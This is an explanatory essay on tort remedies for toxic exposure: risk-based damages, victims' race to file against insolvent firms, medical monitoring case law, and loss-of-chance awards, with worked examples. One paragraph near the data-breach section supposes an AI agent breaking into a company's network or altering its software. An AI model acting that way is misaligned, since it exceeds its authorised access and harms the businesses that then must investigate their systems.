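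Hindsight is less useful when somebody has drunk solvent and will not know for nine years whether it has made her ill. A judge might distinguish her case on that ground, but she would still have to overcome the broader ruling that a risk is not by itself a concrete injury in a suit for damages. Congress could not simply pass a law letting everyone exposed to a risk sue for damages in federal court, because the justices also held that Congress cannot create an injury by declaring one. State courts are not bound by Article III, so a state's judges or legislators could adopt increased-risk damages.

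### Letting the victim choose

Porat and Stein (2009), in *Liability for Future Harm*, argue that courts should compensate victims for a wrongfully created risk whenever it is substantial. A victim could then claim her expected harm immediately, or wait and claim the full loss if it occurs. For example, someone with a 10 percent chance of a $500,000 loss could claim $50,000 now if she doubts that the company responsible will survive, or wait and claim $500,000 if she falls ill.

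Letting victims choose between damages for risk now and damages for injury later could cost the defendant more than the harm it caused if victims know more about their own risk than the court does. Suppose a court values every claim at the group's average risk of 10 percent, but half of the victims know their own risk is 5 percent and the other half know theirs is 15 percent. If the disease would cost each victim 500,000 dollars, the low-risk half will take 50,000 dollars each now, and the high-risk half will wait and collect an average of 75,000 dollars each. The defendant then pays an average of 62,500 dollars per person for an average expected harm of 50,000 dollars.

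Porat and Stein are more concerned that victims might hurt each other by suing early. Every early payment leaves the company with less money for later claimants, so people may sue at once even if they would all rather wait. Porat and Stein say this collective action problem can be solved. How serious it is depends on the company's assets and the cost of suing.

### When victims race to file

*Do Exposure Suits Produce a Race to File* (Miceli and Segerson 2002) models the problem in three periods. In the first, an injurer decides how much to spend on care, which lowers the probability of an accident. If an accident happens in the second, it exposes a group of people to a hazard. In the third, each exposed person falls ill with probability q and, if ill, loses D. Some people have a higher q than others, perhaps because they lived closer to the accident. A lawsuit costs the victim c_v and the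 injurer c_i. The injurer is strictly liable, and victims always win.

If an injurer can pay every victim in full, a victim who sues when exposed expects a net recovery of qD − c_v. If she waits, she sues only if she falls ill, so she expects q(D − c_v). Waiting is better by (1 − q)c_v, the expected saving from not suing if she stays healthy. She has reason to sue early only if she fears that other claimants will exhaust the injurer's assets first.

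To illustrate that fear, suppose a leak exposes 20 people living next to the plant, who now have a 60 percent chance of a disease, and 100 people farther away, who have a 4 percent chance. The disease costs each victim 100,000 dollars, and a lawsuit costs each side 5,000. About 16 people will fall ill, 12 of them from the high-risk group. If everyone waited to sue until they fell ill, the company would need 16 times 105,000 dollars, or 1.68 million, to cover damages and its own legal costs. The table compares what each person can expect, after legal costs, if the company has less than that and if it has slightly more.

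| Company's assets | What the victims do | Each high-risk victim expects | Each low-risk victim expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.25 million | Everyone waits | $40,875 | $2,725 |
| $1.25 million | The high-risk group sues at exposure | $52,500 | $0 |
| $1.70 million | Everyone waits | $57,000 | $3,800 |
| $1.70 million | The high-risk group sues at exposure | $55,000 | $3,600 |

With 1.25 million dollars, the company goes bankrupt whatever the victims do, and they can't all agree to wait. If everyone else waited, one high-risk victim could sue at once, collect her full 60,000 dollars and keep 55,000 after costs, which is more than the 40,875 she would expect from waiting. The other victims have the same reason to sue. If all 20 do, the company has 1.15 million dollars after its legal costs to pay 1.2 million in claims, so each victim receives 57,500. Anyone who had waited would have found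 almost nothing left.

The 100 low-risk victims do not join the race to sue, because a 4 percent chance of losing 100,000 dollars makes an early claim worth at most 4,000 dollars and the lawsuit costs 5,000. In general, victims do not sue at exposure if their probability of injury, q, is below c_v/D, the cost of suing divided by the loss. This is why Miceli and Segerson find that some victims always stay out of the race as long as suing costs something, even when bankruptcy is inevitable.

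They derive the full result by supposing that everybody above some threshold probability sues at exposure and everybody else waits. What a victim gains by waiting then depends on how many people are above the threshold:

- If the early suits use up all the assets, waiting is worth nothing. A victim sues early if the fraction of her expected damages that the injurer can pay exceeds c_v.
- If some money remains, but too little to cover the legal costs of everyone who will fall ill, sick victims keep suing until a suit brings in no more than it costs. Waiting is still worth nothing, so a victim sues early if qD exceeds c_v.
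- If more money remains, a sick victim can recover an amount r that is greater than c_v. Waiting is then worth q(r − c_v), and a victim sues early only if q is greater than c_v / (D − r + c_v).

In equilibrium, nobody wants to depart from the threshold if everyone else follows it. Miceli and Segerson prove that such a threshold always exists. They also prove that it is below one when bankruptcy is inevitable, so at least some people may race. This is because a victim who is almost certain to fall ill saves hardly anything in legal costs by waiting, and she will not be paid in full if she waits.

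With 1.7 million dollars, the company can instead pay everyone who falls ill. If the others wait, a high-risk victim expects 57,000 dollars from waiting and 55,000 from suing early, so she waits too. An equilibrium in which victims don't race to sue always exists when the injurer could pay all the claims that follow illness.

It may not be the only one, however. If all 20 high-risk victims sue at exposure, the company has to defend 20 lawsuits from that group instead of the 12 it would have faced later. The extra eight cost it 40,000 dollars and raise its total bill to 1.72 million, which is more than it has. A high-risk victim who expects the other 19 to sue would get about 54,650 dollars by waiting, slightly less than the 55,000 she gets by suing with them. She therefore sues too, and the victims' fear of bankruptcy causes the bankruptcy. All of them end up worse off than if they had all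 waited. If the company had a little more than 1.72 million dollars in assets, it could cover the extra lawsuits, and victims would have no reason to rush to sue.

Miceli and Segerson think the equilibrium without a race may be more likely, since every victim prefers it. But each victim would have to trust more than a hundred strangers, and their lawyers, to wait. A court could make waiting safer by setting aside part of the company's assets for people who fall ill later, though it would have to estimate how many will.

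### What the race does to care

In this model, allowing early suits need not deter injurers better or produce more litigation, though economists had usually assumed it would do both. Suppose the victims' probabilities of falling ill are spread evenly from zero to one. Half of them will fall ill, so half will sue if the law makes everyone wait. If only those above 60 percent sue at exposure and leave nothing for the rest to collect, just 40 percent of victims ever sue.

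If an accident would bankrupt an injurer anyway, the injurer loses everything it owns whether victims sue early or late, so early suits give it no new reason to be careful. Early suits improve care only when the race to sue bankrupts an injurer that would otherwise have survived, and in that case every victim ends up worse off than if all had waited.

That conclusion depends on two of the model's assumptions. Miceli and Segerson ignore discounting and the delay before illness, and say that this does not affect the qualitative results. But a company that discounts the future heavily has more to lose from an early bankruptcy than a late one, so an early suit could make it more careful where the model predicts no change. The model also assumes that only the victims' claims can bankrupt the company. Miceli and Segerson cite their own earlier work on companies that fail for unrelated reasons,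 where early suits do improve deterrence.

The model also assumes that each victim and the court know q, but the toxicologist in *Ayers* could not have supplied that number for any resident.

### Windfalls, shortfalls and extra suits

The early suits in the example compensate people rather badly. Of the 20 high-risk victims, about eight stay well and keep $57,500 each. The 12 who fall ill receive the same amount, though each loses $100,000. About four people from the low-risk group also fall ill and get nothing, because the high-risk victims have already taken all the money. Miceli and Segerson describe this as a change in priority, because early suits give the most heavily exposed people first claim on the company's assets, while the usual rule treats everyone who falls ill alike.

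Even when the defendant can pay in full, judges have objected that increased-risk damages don't match the losses people actually suffer. The *Ayers* majority discussed a case about contaminated wells in Woburn, Massachusetts, in which a federal court said that probability-based awards would give a "windfall" to people who never develop cancer and seriously undercompensate those who do. If someone who drank the water has a 10 percent risk and falls ill, she has received only a tenth of her loss, while nine others with the same risk have received the same amount for an illness they will never have.

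According to Miceli and Segerson, Glen Robinson replied in *Probabilistic Causation and Compensation for Tortious Risk* (1985) that victims could spend their awards on insurance that pays in full if the disease appears. If the insurer charged only the expected loss, 50,000 dollars would buy the drinker 500,000 dollars of cover against a 10 percent risk. Of ten drinkers who did this, the one who fell ill would receive the whole sum, and the nine who stayed well would have spent their awards on protection.

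This would work less neatly in practice. An insurer that added 20 percent for its costs would sell only about 417,000 dollars of cover for that price. It would also struggle to tell which illnesses the solvent had caused, so it would probably insure the disease whatever its cause. The drinker in the opening example already had a 5 percent chance of the disease before the leak. Covering her whole 15 percent risk would cost 75,000 dollars, and her award would pay for two thirds of that. This is fair to the company, because the solvent causes two thirds of the illnesses among people like her. But she would need another 25,000 dollars to be fully insured, and many people would spend the award on something else. A court that worried about this could order the defendant to buy the policies instead of paying cash.

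The number of suits is a harder problem. Robinson himself wrote that allowing claims for risk might multiply suits "by several orders of magnitude". If a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-thousand chance of illness, a thousand people could sue at exposure for every one who could sue after falling ill. Porat and Stein's requirement that the risk be substantial would exclude most of these claims, and a class action could combine others. But that requirement would also excuse a company that imposes a tiny risk on millions of people, even if the total expected harm is large. Miceli and Segerson's finding that suits may become less common doesn't solve this problem, because it depends on early suits leaving too little money for later ones.

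### Whether a risk is itself an injury

The judges in these cases also disagreed about whether an increased risk of disease is itself an injury. New Jersey judges said it was, but refused to compensate it. In *Rothwell*, the House of Lords required the workers to be worse off and held that an unrealized risk did not make them so. Philosophers of law have argued about whether someone who is exposed to a danger but never falls ill has lost anything.

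Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that a risk of harm is itself a harm, much as a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. A lottery ticket has a price before the draw, and a thief who takes it has taken something from its owner even if the number would not have won. By the same reasoning, the drinker was worse off as soon as the solvent raised her chance of disease, and damages would compensate that loss whether or not she later fell ill. If she did fall ill and sued again, the court would have to avoid counting the same loss twice.

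Stephen Perry rejects this view in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* (1995) and other work. He argues that a statement like "she has a 10 percent risk" may mean only that about 10 in every 100 people like her will fall ill. Whatever determines whether she falls ill may already be in her body, in which case 10 of the 100 will suffer a serious loss and the other 90 have lost nothing. The figure also depends on whom we count as like her. If we compare her only with other nonsmokers, her risk may drop to 6 percent, though nothing about her has changed. It would be odd if the size of her injury depended on which group a statistician chose.

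The objection is weaker if some illnesses depend on events that are truly random, because exposure could then change the exposed person's own prospects and not just our information about them. Uncertainty may also lead her to pay for tests or lie awake worrying. But Stephen Perry can accept that these economic and emotional losses are harms caused by the risk without accepting that the risk itself is a harm.

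American courts sometimes compensate such losses, though often under strict conditions. Some award damages for emotional distress only to plaintiffs who also suffered a physical injury, while others award them to anyone the defendant physically endangered. Michael Buckley, a railroad worker whose employer negligently exposed him to asbestos for three years, sued over his fear of cancer and the cost of medical tests. The Supreme Court rejected both claims in 1997 because he had no symptoms. Even when a claim for fear succeeds, the damages depend on how frightened the plaintiff is, which may have little to do with the size of the risk. A calm person with a 30 percent chance of cancer could receive less than an anxious one with a 1 percent chance.

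David McCarthy sets out a risk-liability theory in *Liability and Risk* (1996). He suggests that our practice of making people pay compensation reflects a deeper principle that people are liable for imposing risks on others. Courts usually award damages only after harm occurs, but those damages could be one way of paying for risk, since they can cost an actor the same on average as a charge for the risk itself.

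Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein have criticized closely related ideas for failing to fit central features of negligence law. For example, a careless driver who hits nobody owes nothing, although he imposed as much risk as one who hits a child. Toby Handfield and Trevor Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against these objections in *Is the Risk-Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?* (2005), and think it could also help people reason about reforms. If they are right, the choice between early and late payment is largely practical and depends on whether the late payment will ever be made.

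In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022; Ronen Perry, not Stephen) would let people sue over a foreseeable and unreasonable risk without having to show any harm, to try to avoid the argument over whether risk is a harm. They point out that negligence law already imposes a duty to take reasonable care and treats careless conduct as a breach, yet gives the person in danger no remedy until she is hurt. They also consider the carelessness a moral wrong to that person whether or not she is later hurt. And if tort law is supposed to prevent inefficient conduct, they see no reason for it to wait for an accident.

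Adar and Perry describe a smoker who sued a tobacco company because smoking had increased her risk of lung cancer. Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed her claim in 2008 because a threat of future harm was not enough. Under the rule they propose, she could sue over an unreasonable risk before she became ill. The remedies they consider include injunctions, nominal damages, punitive damages, making the defendant give up its profit, and damages based on the risk. Only damages based on the risk would charge the company in proportion to the danger, and even they would not cover a reasonable risk, as a risk charge would.

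Other scholars want to keep the requirement of harm. Sheila Scheuerman's *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure* (2012) opposes damages for mere exposure, and courts have worried about where such liability would end. Adar and Perry quote a federal appeals court that rejected the idea that a pedestrian has a claim against every driver who might hit him. If a speeding driver gives a pedestrian a one-in-a-million chance of a $5 million injury, the expected harm is $5. Nobody would sue for that, and hearing the case would cost the court far more. Yet a driver who passes a thousand pedestrians this way imposes an expected harm of $5,000.

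The state could collect that money through a public charge, without an injured plaintiff. A legislature can tax a dangerous activity without showing that it has harmed anyone in particular, so the state does not have to settle whether risk is an injury, and nobody has to prove standing to sue. Collecting the charge at the time of the act also brings in the money before exposed people have any reason to race each other to court. However, the person drinking from a well that contains solvent might receive none of it, and officials would still have to quantify her risk, which the toxicologist in New Jersey could not do even after the chemicals had reached the wells.

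## Medical monitoring: paying for tests after exposure

At the New Jersey trial, the toxicologist could not say how much the residents' risk had risen, but Susan Daum, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, listed the tests they needed to watch for the diseases and estimated the annual cost of each. The jury awarded $8,204,500 for the tests, an average of about $24,200 for each of the 339 residents. A court can calculate a medical monitoring award without knowing how likely the illness is, because the award pays for tests.

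A lower appeals court struck out the money for tests because nobody had shown that cancer was reasonably probable. The New Jersey Supreme Court restored it in 1987, in the same decision that refused damages for the risk itself. It treated the risk claim as one for harm to the residents' health and life expectancy, and the testing claim as one for financial loss, because a doctor had advised them to pay for tests they would not have needed if the township had run its landfill properly.

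### What a claimant must prove

Courts that allow the claim set slightly different conditions. One of the clearest lists comes from *Donovan v. Philip Morris*, a case brought by longtime smokers aged fifty or over who did not have cancer. They said Philip Morris could have designed Marlboro cigarettes that delivered far fewer carcinogens, and they wanted it to pay for low-dose CT scans, which can find lung tumors early. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2009) held that each smoker would have to prove seven things:

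- The defendant was negligent.
- The negligence caused what followed.
- It exposed her to a hazardous substance that produced at least subcellular changes, and these substantially increased her risk of a serious disease.
- An effective test can reliably detect the disease early.
- Early detection and prompt treatment will significantly reduce the risk of death or the severity of the disease.
- A doctor following the usual standard of care would consider regular tests reasonably necessary.
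- The tests have a reasonable cost, which she must state as a present value.

The judges required a substantial increase in risk but set no particular amount, so the woman whose chance of liver disease rose from 5 to 15 percent would not have to prove those figures. But she would lose if no test could find the disease early, or if early treatment worked no better than late treatment. The remedy gives nothing to people at risk of diseases that medicine can't yet catch in time, even though the same exposure leaves them worse off.

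Philip Morris argued that the smokers needed outward symptoms to claim. The judges replied with the example of a violently shaken baby, whose family can recover the cost of a brain scan even if the scan finds nothing wrong. They thought the damage to the smokers' lung tissue, together with the medical need for scans, could be enough. They left open whether somebody exposed to a known carcinogen could claim before any change in her cells.

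The smokers had known for years that smoking was dangerous, and Massachusetts normally gives plaintiffs three years to sue. But they said that no useful scan had existed until shortly before they sued. The judges agreed that, if this was true, the claim was in time. A new test can therefore create a liability for conduct from decades earlier, and no company could have planned for it. The judges also allowed any smoker who later developed cancer to sue again.

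### Lump sums, funds and injunctions

A court can award the cost of tests as a lump sum, which the claimant may spend on something else. It can instead set up a fund that pays for the tests people actually have, or issue an injunction ordering the defendant to finance a testing program. The smokers in *Donovan* wanted a program, which they said would need staff, equipment, quality checks and a system for following up results. The Massachusetts judges treated their individual claims as ordinary claims for future medical expenses, and postponed the question of the program until a federal judge had decided whether the smokers could sue as a class.

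Michael Buckley, the railroad worker who feared cancer after three years of exposure to asbestos, asked for a lump sum to cover medical tests at 950 dollars a year for 36 years. The total was 34,200 dollars, or about 20,700 dollars discounted at 3 percent. The U.S. Supreme Court (1997) noted that one group of asbestos manufacturers had settled with people already injured by asbestos for an average of about 12,500 dollars each, which is less than the tests would have cost for Buckley, who was healthy.

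The justices also doubted that asbestos was the reason Buckley needed all the tests. His own expert conceded that the American Cancer Society already recommended regular colon cancer screening, and would not rule out that a smoker like Buckley would benefit from chest X-rays anyway. Federal rules already made some employers pay for monitoring workers exposed to asbestos, so a lump sum might pay for the same tests twice. But the ruling was fairly narrow. The justices refused to give railroad workers an unrestricted right to a lump sum under the federal statute that covers them, but did not rule out a more limited remedy. They noted that several of the state courts that allowed healthy people to claim had preferred a fund or rejected lump sums. New Jersey's court, one of these, let the residents keep their lump sum but recommended a court-supervised fund for future cases, though Harden (1989),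 in *Remedies*, describes the fund as a requirement.

A fund reserves money for tests, but it may let the defendant pay later. Suppose 10,000 people drink from the wells polluted by the solvent, and each needs a 200-dollar test every year for twenty years, starting in 2036. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a lump sum would cost the company 30.6 million dollars in 2036. If the company could instead pay the fund 2 million dollars a year as the bills arrived, and discounted at 12 percent, it would value the obligation at only 16.7 million. With yearly payments, the residents would also lose their remaining tests if the company failed in 2043. A judge could avoid both problems by ordering the company to pay the full amount into the fund at the start and returning whatever people didn't use.

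### Whether a healthy person has an injury

Massachusetts allowed its smokers to sue, but New York rejected a nearly identical claim. The New York plaintiffs were also over fifty, had smoked Marlboros heavily and wanted Philip Morris to pay for low-dose CT scans. In *Caronia v Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2013), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals held that they could not bring a separate claim for monitoring because they had alleged no physical injury or damage to property. New Yorkers can recover the cost of tests only as part of the damages for a tort that has already injured them.

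The majority accepted that testing benefits public health and might even save the defendant money. But it feared that "tens of millions" of people could sue, a figure it took from the Buckley decision, and that healthy claimants would use up money the sick need. It also thought that judges lacked the expertise to run a medical program and that legislators were better placed to study the costs. The fear that money will run out is reasonable when the defendant is close to bankruptcy, as the race to file shows. It is a less convincing reason to protect a large tobacco company, and a court could deal with it case by case.

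In dissent, Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman pointed out that lung cancer typically causes symptoms only after it has spread, when survival rates are in the single digits. If a smoker has to wait for symptoms before she can claim a scan, it will usually come too late to save her. Missouri's highest court reasoned similarly in 2007, holding that requiring a physical injury was inconsistent with the purpose of monitoring. The New York majority's rule makes sense for compensating people for harm they have suffered, but it defeats the purpose of monitoring, which is to reduce future harm.

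Most recent decisions have nevertheless followed New York's approach. In *Berry v. City of Chicago* (2020), residents said the city had disturbed lead pipes while replacing water mains, and they wanted it to pay for tests. The Illinois Supreme Court held that an increased risk of harm is not itself an injury. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023), a suit against a chemical firm, New Hampshire's highest court likewise held that the "mere existence of an increased risk" was not enough for a monitoring claim (Insurance Journal, 2023). Delaware's highest court ruled similarly that year.

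The Colorado Court of Appeals relied on these cases in *Smith v. Terumo BCT, Inc.* (2025). Edward Smith lived near two plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a gas known to cause cancer. He sued on behalf of his neighbors for the cost of medical tests, excluding anyone who already had cancer from the gas. The company's emissions were within its state permit. Smith argued that needing to pay for tests was itself an economic injury, much as the New Jersey judges had reasoned in 1987. The court replied that this confused an injury with the damages that follow from it. It agreed with Michigan's highest court, which had held in 2005 that a negligence plaintiff can recover financial losses only if they result from a present injury to a person or property.

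Courts therefore disagree about whether the claimant's loss is the price of the tests, which she suffers as soon as her doctor recommends them, or has to be bodily harm, which she may never suffer. The Colorado approach fits the usual rules of negligence better, because people ordinarily can't sue a careless stranger merely for costing them money. But a woman who pays for yearly scans because a company polluted her well has lost money, and the company could have prevented that.

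Some claimants try to avoid the problem by showing that the substance has changed their bodies. This worked for the smokers in Massachusetts. Smith argued that his body had absorbed the gas, but the judges found that absorbing a chemical does not necessarily alter the body's structure or function, and that he had offered no facts about changes in his own body. They did not decide whether a proven but harmless change would count. If it does, a claimant's right to sue may depend on how small a change laboratories can detect in her cells, and better instruments would let more people sue. *Tort Law — Proof of Harm in Tobacco Cases* (2010), a comment on *Donovan*, observes that modern medicine has blurred the line between being ill and being at risk of illness.

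Smith's suit lasted nearly six years, from December 2019 until he lost his appeal in October 2025, partly because a trial judge took three years to rule on one of his motions. That delay would have made even a victory much less useful, because doctors need to catch the disease early.

### A fire in Georgia

In September 2024, a fire at the Bio-Lab chemical plant in Rockdale County, Georgia, released smoke containing toxic chemicals such as hydrogen cyanide. Officials ordered more than 17,000 people to leave. Residents and businesses sued in federal court and asked for an injunction requiring the company and its owners to fund a monitoring program, but they did not base their claims on a present physical injury. The federal judge could not tell whether Georgia law allowed this, so she asked the state's highest court.

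The Supreme Court of Georgia answered only part of her question in *Bio-Lab, Inc. et al. v. Fannie Tartt et al* (2026), decided on August 18. The judges said that the residents must first show a legally cognizable injury, meaning a wrong that Georgia law recognizes. The residents must then meet the usual conditions for an injunction. Money damages must be inadequate, and any future injury they ask the court to prevent must be imminent rather than remote. The judges left it to the federal court to apply these rules. They declined to say whether an injunction could include a monitoring program, because they thought federal law probably determined what form an injunction could take. The opinion was still open to reconsideration when it was issued.

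After the decision, the residents may still have an argument based on their property. Georgia recognizes an invasion of property rights as an injury even if the owner can't prove any financial loss, and the residents had sued for trespass and nuisance as well as negligence. Smoke drifting into a home might therefore count as the injury, with tests as part of the remedy. The requirement that a threatened injury be imminent would be harder to meet if the illness might not appear for twenty years. The judges expressed no view on either point.

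The American Tort Reform Association's *Bio-Lab, Inc. v. Fannie Tartt et al* (2026) summarizes the case against the residents. The association, which campaigns to limit civil liability, argued that letting uninjured people recover is bad policy and that any such change should come from legislators.

### Legislatures and the Restatement

State legislatures have both restricted and expanded claims for monitoring costs. Louisiana's highest court allowed workers exposed to asbestos to bring such claims in 1998, but the legislature overrode the decision the next year. Vermont passed a statute allowing them in 2022, after a Saint-Gobain plant had polluted wells around Bennington. Under the statute, people with no present injury or disease can claim monitoring costs from the owner or operator of a large facility that wrongfully released a toxic substance. They have to show that the exposure increased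 their risk of a disease, but not that they will probably get it. The limit to large facilities excludes many small businesses, which are the least likely to have money left when an illness appears.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements of general legal rules, which many courts follow. Under a rule drafted for its latest Restatement of tort law, someone whose wrongful conduct significantly increases another person's risk of serious bodily harm can owe the cost of reasonable monitoring even if no bodily harm has appeared. The Georgia judges cited a 2024 draft for its definition of monitoring and its account of a dispute over whether monitoring is a separate claim or a remedy for other claims. They did not say whether they would adopt the rule.

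Critics, including many lawyers who defend companies, object that a Restatement should describe the law and that most of the recent decisions reject claims from people without symptoms. The Colorado judges found such a trend, but Missouri, West Virginia and Massachusetts have allowed these claims, and the Institute can choose a minority rule it finds better reasoned. Critics also make a practical objection that is harder to answer. Nearly everybody has had some exposure to a carcinogen, so the number of people who could claim depends heavily on how judges interpret "significantly".

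### What the remedy charges for

Suppose 10,000 people drink from the polluted wells, each has an added 1 in 1,000 risk of disease, and each case causes a loss of 2 million dollars. About ten additional people will fall ill, so the expected harm is 20 million dollars. Testing everyone at 200 dollars a year for twenty years would cost 40 million dollars before discounting, while a single test at 500 dollars each would cost 5 million. The table shows what happens if the solvent is more or less dangerous.

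| Added risk for each person | Expected harm | Cost of yearly tests | Cost of a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $2 million | $40 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 million | $40 million | $5 million |
| 1 in 200 | $100 million | $40 million | $5 million |

The cost of the tests depends on how many people need them and what each test costs, not on how dangerous the exposure is. If monitoring were the company's only liability, it would pay twice the expected harm in one case with a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a quarter of the expected harm in the other. It would also have little reason to make the leak less dangerous. Spending $3 million to halve everyone's risk would prevent $10 million of expected harm, but the company would save nothing if all 10,000 people still needed the tests. It would save money only by exposing fewer people or by reducing the risk so far that a court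 no longer considered it substantial.

Unlike most damages, monitoring can reduce the harm itself. If early treatment cut the loss in each case from 2 million dollars to 800,000, the ten cases would cost 8 million instead of 20 million. Adding the price of testing would bring the total to 13 million with the single test and 48 million with yearly tests, so the single test would be well worth having, but yearly tests would leave everyone together worse off than no tests. The Massachusetts list covers whether doctors consider the tests necessary and whether their price is reasonable, but not directly whether they prevent more harm than they cost.

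If the company paid for the single test and later compensated everyone who fell ill, it would pay the full 13 million dollars and, apart from the delay, have the right incentive. If it had closed by then, it would have paid only the 5 million for tests. Courts that allow monitoring therefore still rely on later damages to cover the rest of the harm, and bankruptcy or lost evidence can still prevent victims from recovering them.

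A small early payment can matter more to a company than a large late one. Suppose the company discounts at 12 percent and is certain to stay solvent. In 2026, when the leak begins, it would value a 5-million-dollar bill for tests in 2036 at about 1.6 million dollars, and the full 20 million dollars of expected damages, payable in 2049, at only about 1.5 million. The bill for tests is a quarter of the size but has slightly more influence on the decision. Both values are far below the 11.4 million dollars at which society, discounting at 3 percent, would value harm expected in 2045.

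### Data breaches and software

A few courts have considered applying the same idea to stolen data. After burglars took computer drives containing personal information from Tri-West, a health care contractor for the military, a federal judge in Arizona likened the cost of watching for identity fraud to the cost of medical tests. In 2005 she suggested that victims might recover the cost of credit monitoring if they could show that their data was significantly exposed, that their risk of fraud had significantly increased, and that monitoring was necessary and would work. The plaintiffs who relied on this argument lost because they had too little evidence. Two years later, in a case about a hacked bank website, a federal appeals court refused to award credit monitoring costs under Indiana law.

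Georgia may be more receptive. In 2019 its highest court let patients sue a clinic after a hacker stole their records, because they alleged an imminent and substantial risk of identity theft. The judges in *Bio-Lab* cited that case as an example of a cognizable injury. However, stolen data can be misused within days, while a cancer may take decades to develop, so the risk of identity theft is easier to call imminent.

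No court or scholar appears to have extended medical monitoring to AI agents. A company whose network an agent has broken into may not need the extension, since it can usually claim the cost of an investigation as part of its damages. A harder case would be a business that installed software an agent might have altered, and now has to search its systems although nothing has gone wrong. Its position would be much like Smith's in Colorado. If a court awarded it the cost of the search, the amount would depend on the size and complexity of its systems, so a hospital with old, complicated software might receive ten times as much as a bank facing the same risk.

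## Loss of chance: damages in proportion to probability

People who wait to sue until they are ill or dying must still prove what caused their illness, and sometimes nobody can. Suppose a doctor carelessly overlooks a cancer that the patient had a 40 percent chance of surviving, and by the time another doctor finds it, she can't be saved. Her family can show that the doctor was careless, but not that the mistake more likely than not killed her, because she would probably have died anyway. Under the ordinary rule, they get nothing. If her chance had been 51 percent, they would get full damages for her death. The loss-of-chance doctrine lets them claim 40 percent of those damages.

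### Redefining the injury

In December 1974, Leslie Herskovits went to Group Health, a health cooperative in Washington State, with a persistent cough, and a doctor gave him cough medicine. Six months later, a doctor outside the cooperative suspected lung cancer, and tests confirmed it. Herskovits died in 1977, aged 60. His widow sued Group Health. Her medical expert said that a patient with a stage 1 tumor had a 39 percent chance of living five years, and that Herskovits's chance was 25 percent by the time he was diagnosed. A trial judge dismissed her claim because Herskovits would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis.

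Washington's highest court revived the claim, but its judges disagreed about why. Justice Dore, in *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983), thought a jury could treat the drop from 39 to 25 percent as evidence that the delay had caused the death. Otherwise, he wrote, doctors would have a "blanket release from liability" whenever a patient's chance was below one half. Only one colleague joined him. Dore said the widow should not recover all her losses from the death, but he gave no formula for reducing the award.

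Justice Pearson, writing for four judges, kept the usual standard of proof but treated the injury as the husband's reduced chance of survival instead of his death. The widow would have lost if she had to prove that the delay caused his death, but she could show that it had more likely than not reduced his chance of survival. The Washington Supreme Court later noted that a majority in *Herskovits* recognized the claim, although no single opinion had five votes.

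Pearson took this approach from Joseph King, whose 1981 article in the *Yale Law Journal* is the main academic source of the doctrine. King argued that courts should decide what caused a loss separately from how large the loss is. In one of his examples, a doctor misdiagnoses a heart attack that the patient had a 40 percent chance of surviving. King would award 40 percent of the value of the patient's life, taking into account his age, health, earnings and the heart attack he had already had.

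King also warned that judges are tempted to bend the law of causation when the result under the ordinary rule seems unjust. Pearson found an example in New York, where an appeals court had upheld a jury's award of $55,000 for the death of a patient who had, at best, a 40 percent chance of survival. The defendant paid in full for a death it probably hadn't caused, whereas under King's rule it would have paid at most $22,000.

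### The calculation

Chief Justice Marshall, in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), set out the calculation for Massachusetts. Kimiyoshi Matsuyama first complained of heartburn to his doctor, Neil Birnbaum, in July 1995. Birnbaum knew that his patient had a raised risk of stomach cancer, but he did not order the tests that revealed a tumor until May 1999. Matsuyama died that October.

Under Marshall's method, a jury first works out full damages for the death, D. It then estimates the patient's chance of survival just before the mistake, p₀, and the chance that remained after it, p₁:

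Award = D × (p₀ − p₁)

In her example, full damages are $600,000 and the mistake cuts the chance of survival from 45 to 15 percent, so the family receives 30 percent of $600,000, or $180,000. The correct multiplier is the number of percentage points lost. In *Herskovits*, Dore described the drop from 39 to 25 percent both as 14 percent, the difference in percentage points, and as 36 percent, the drop relative to the original 39. Using 36 percent would make the award more than two and a half times as large.

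The jury in *Matsuyama* put full damages at $875,000 and found that the patient had a 37.5 percent chance of survival at the time of the first mistake, so it awarded $328,125 for the lost chance. It awarded another $160,000 for the pain and suffering the negligence caused. The trial judge had not asked the jurors what chance of survival remained after the negligence, so their calculation assumed it was zero. Witnesses had put it between zero and 5 percent, and at 5 percent the award would have been $284,375. Marshall agreed that the judge should have asked, but the award stood because the defendants had not objected on that ground at trial.

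Marshall's formula gives too little if some patients survive the mistake and only the families of those who die can claim. Of 100 patients whose chance of survival falls from 45 to 15 percent, 55 would have died anyway and 85 now die, so the mistakes cause 30 deaths. If each of the 85 families receives 30 percent of full damages, the total equals 25.5 full awards. To cover 30 deaths, each family would need 30/85 of full damages, or about 35 percent. The doctor could instead pay 30 percent to all 100 patients, including the 15 who survive. Subtracting one chance from the other therefore gives the right price for the risk at the time of the mistake, but the result is somewhat low once the court knows that the patient has died. The two figures agree only if the mistake leaves the patient no chance of survival.

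### One hundred patients

The choice of rule affects a clinic's incentives. Suppose a clinic negligently treats 100 patients and all of them die. If each would have had a 40 percent chance of surviving with proper care, the negligence caused about 40 of the deaths. No family can prove causation, so under the ordinary rule the clinic pays nothing. With proportional damages, it pays each family 40 percent of a full award, or 40 full awards in total. If each patient would have had a 60 percent chance, every family can prove causation, and under the ordinary rule the clinic pays 100 full awards although its negligence caused only about 60 of the deaths.

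| Chance of survival with proper care | Deaths caused by negligence | Full awards under the ordinary rule | Equivalent full awards if damages are always proportional | Equivalent full awards if damages are proportional only below one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 80% | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose each death costs 1 million dollars, and the clinic could prevent all 100 mistakes by spending 10 million on extra tests. For patients with a 40 percent chance of survival, the tests would prevent 40 million dollars of harm, but under the ordinary rule they would not reduce the damages the clinic pays, however many patients it treated. A hospital that treats equal numbers of patients with 40 and 60 percent chances would pay roughly the right total, but it would have no financial reason to take care with the sicker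 half.

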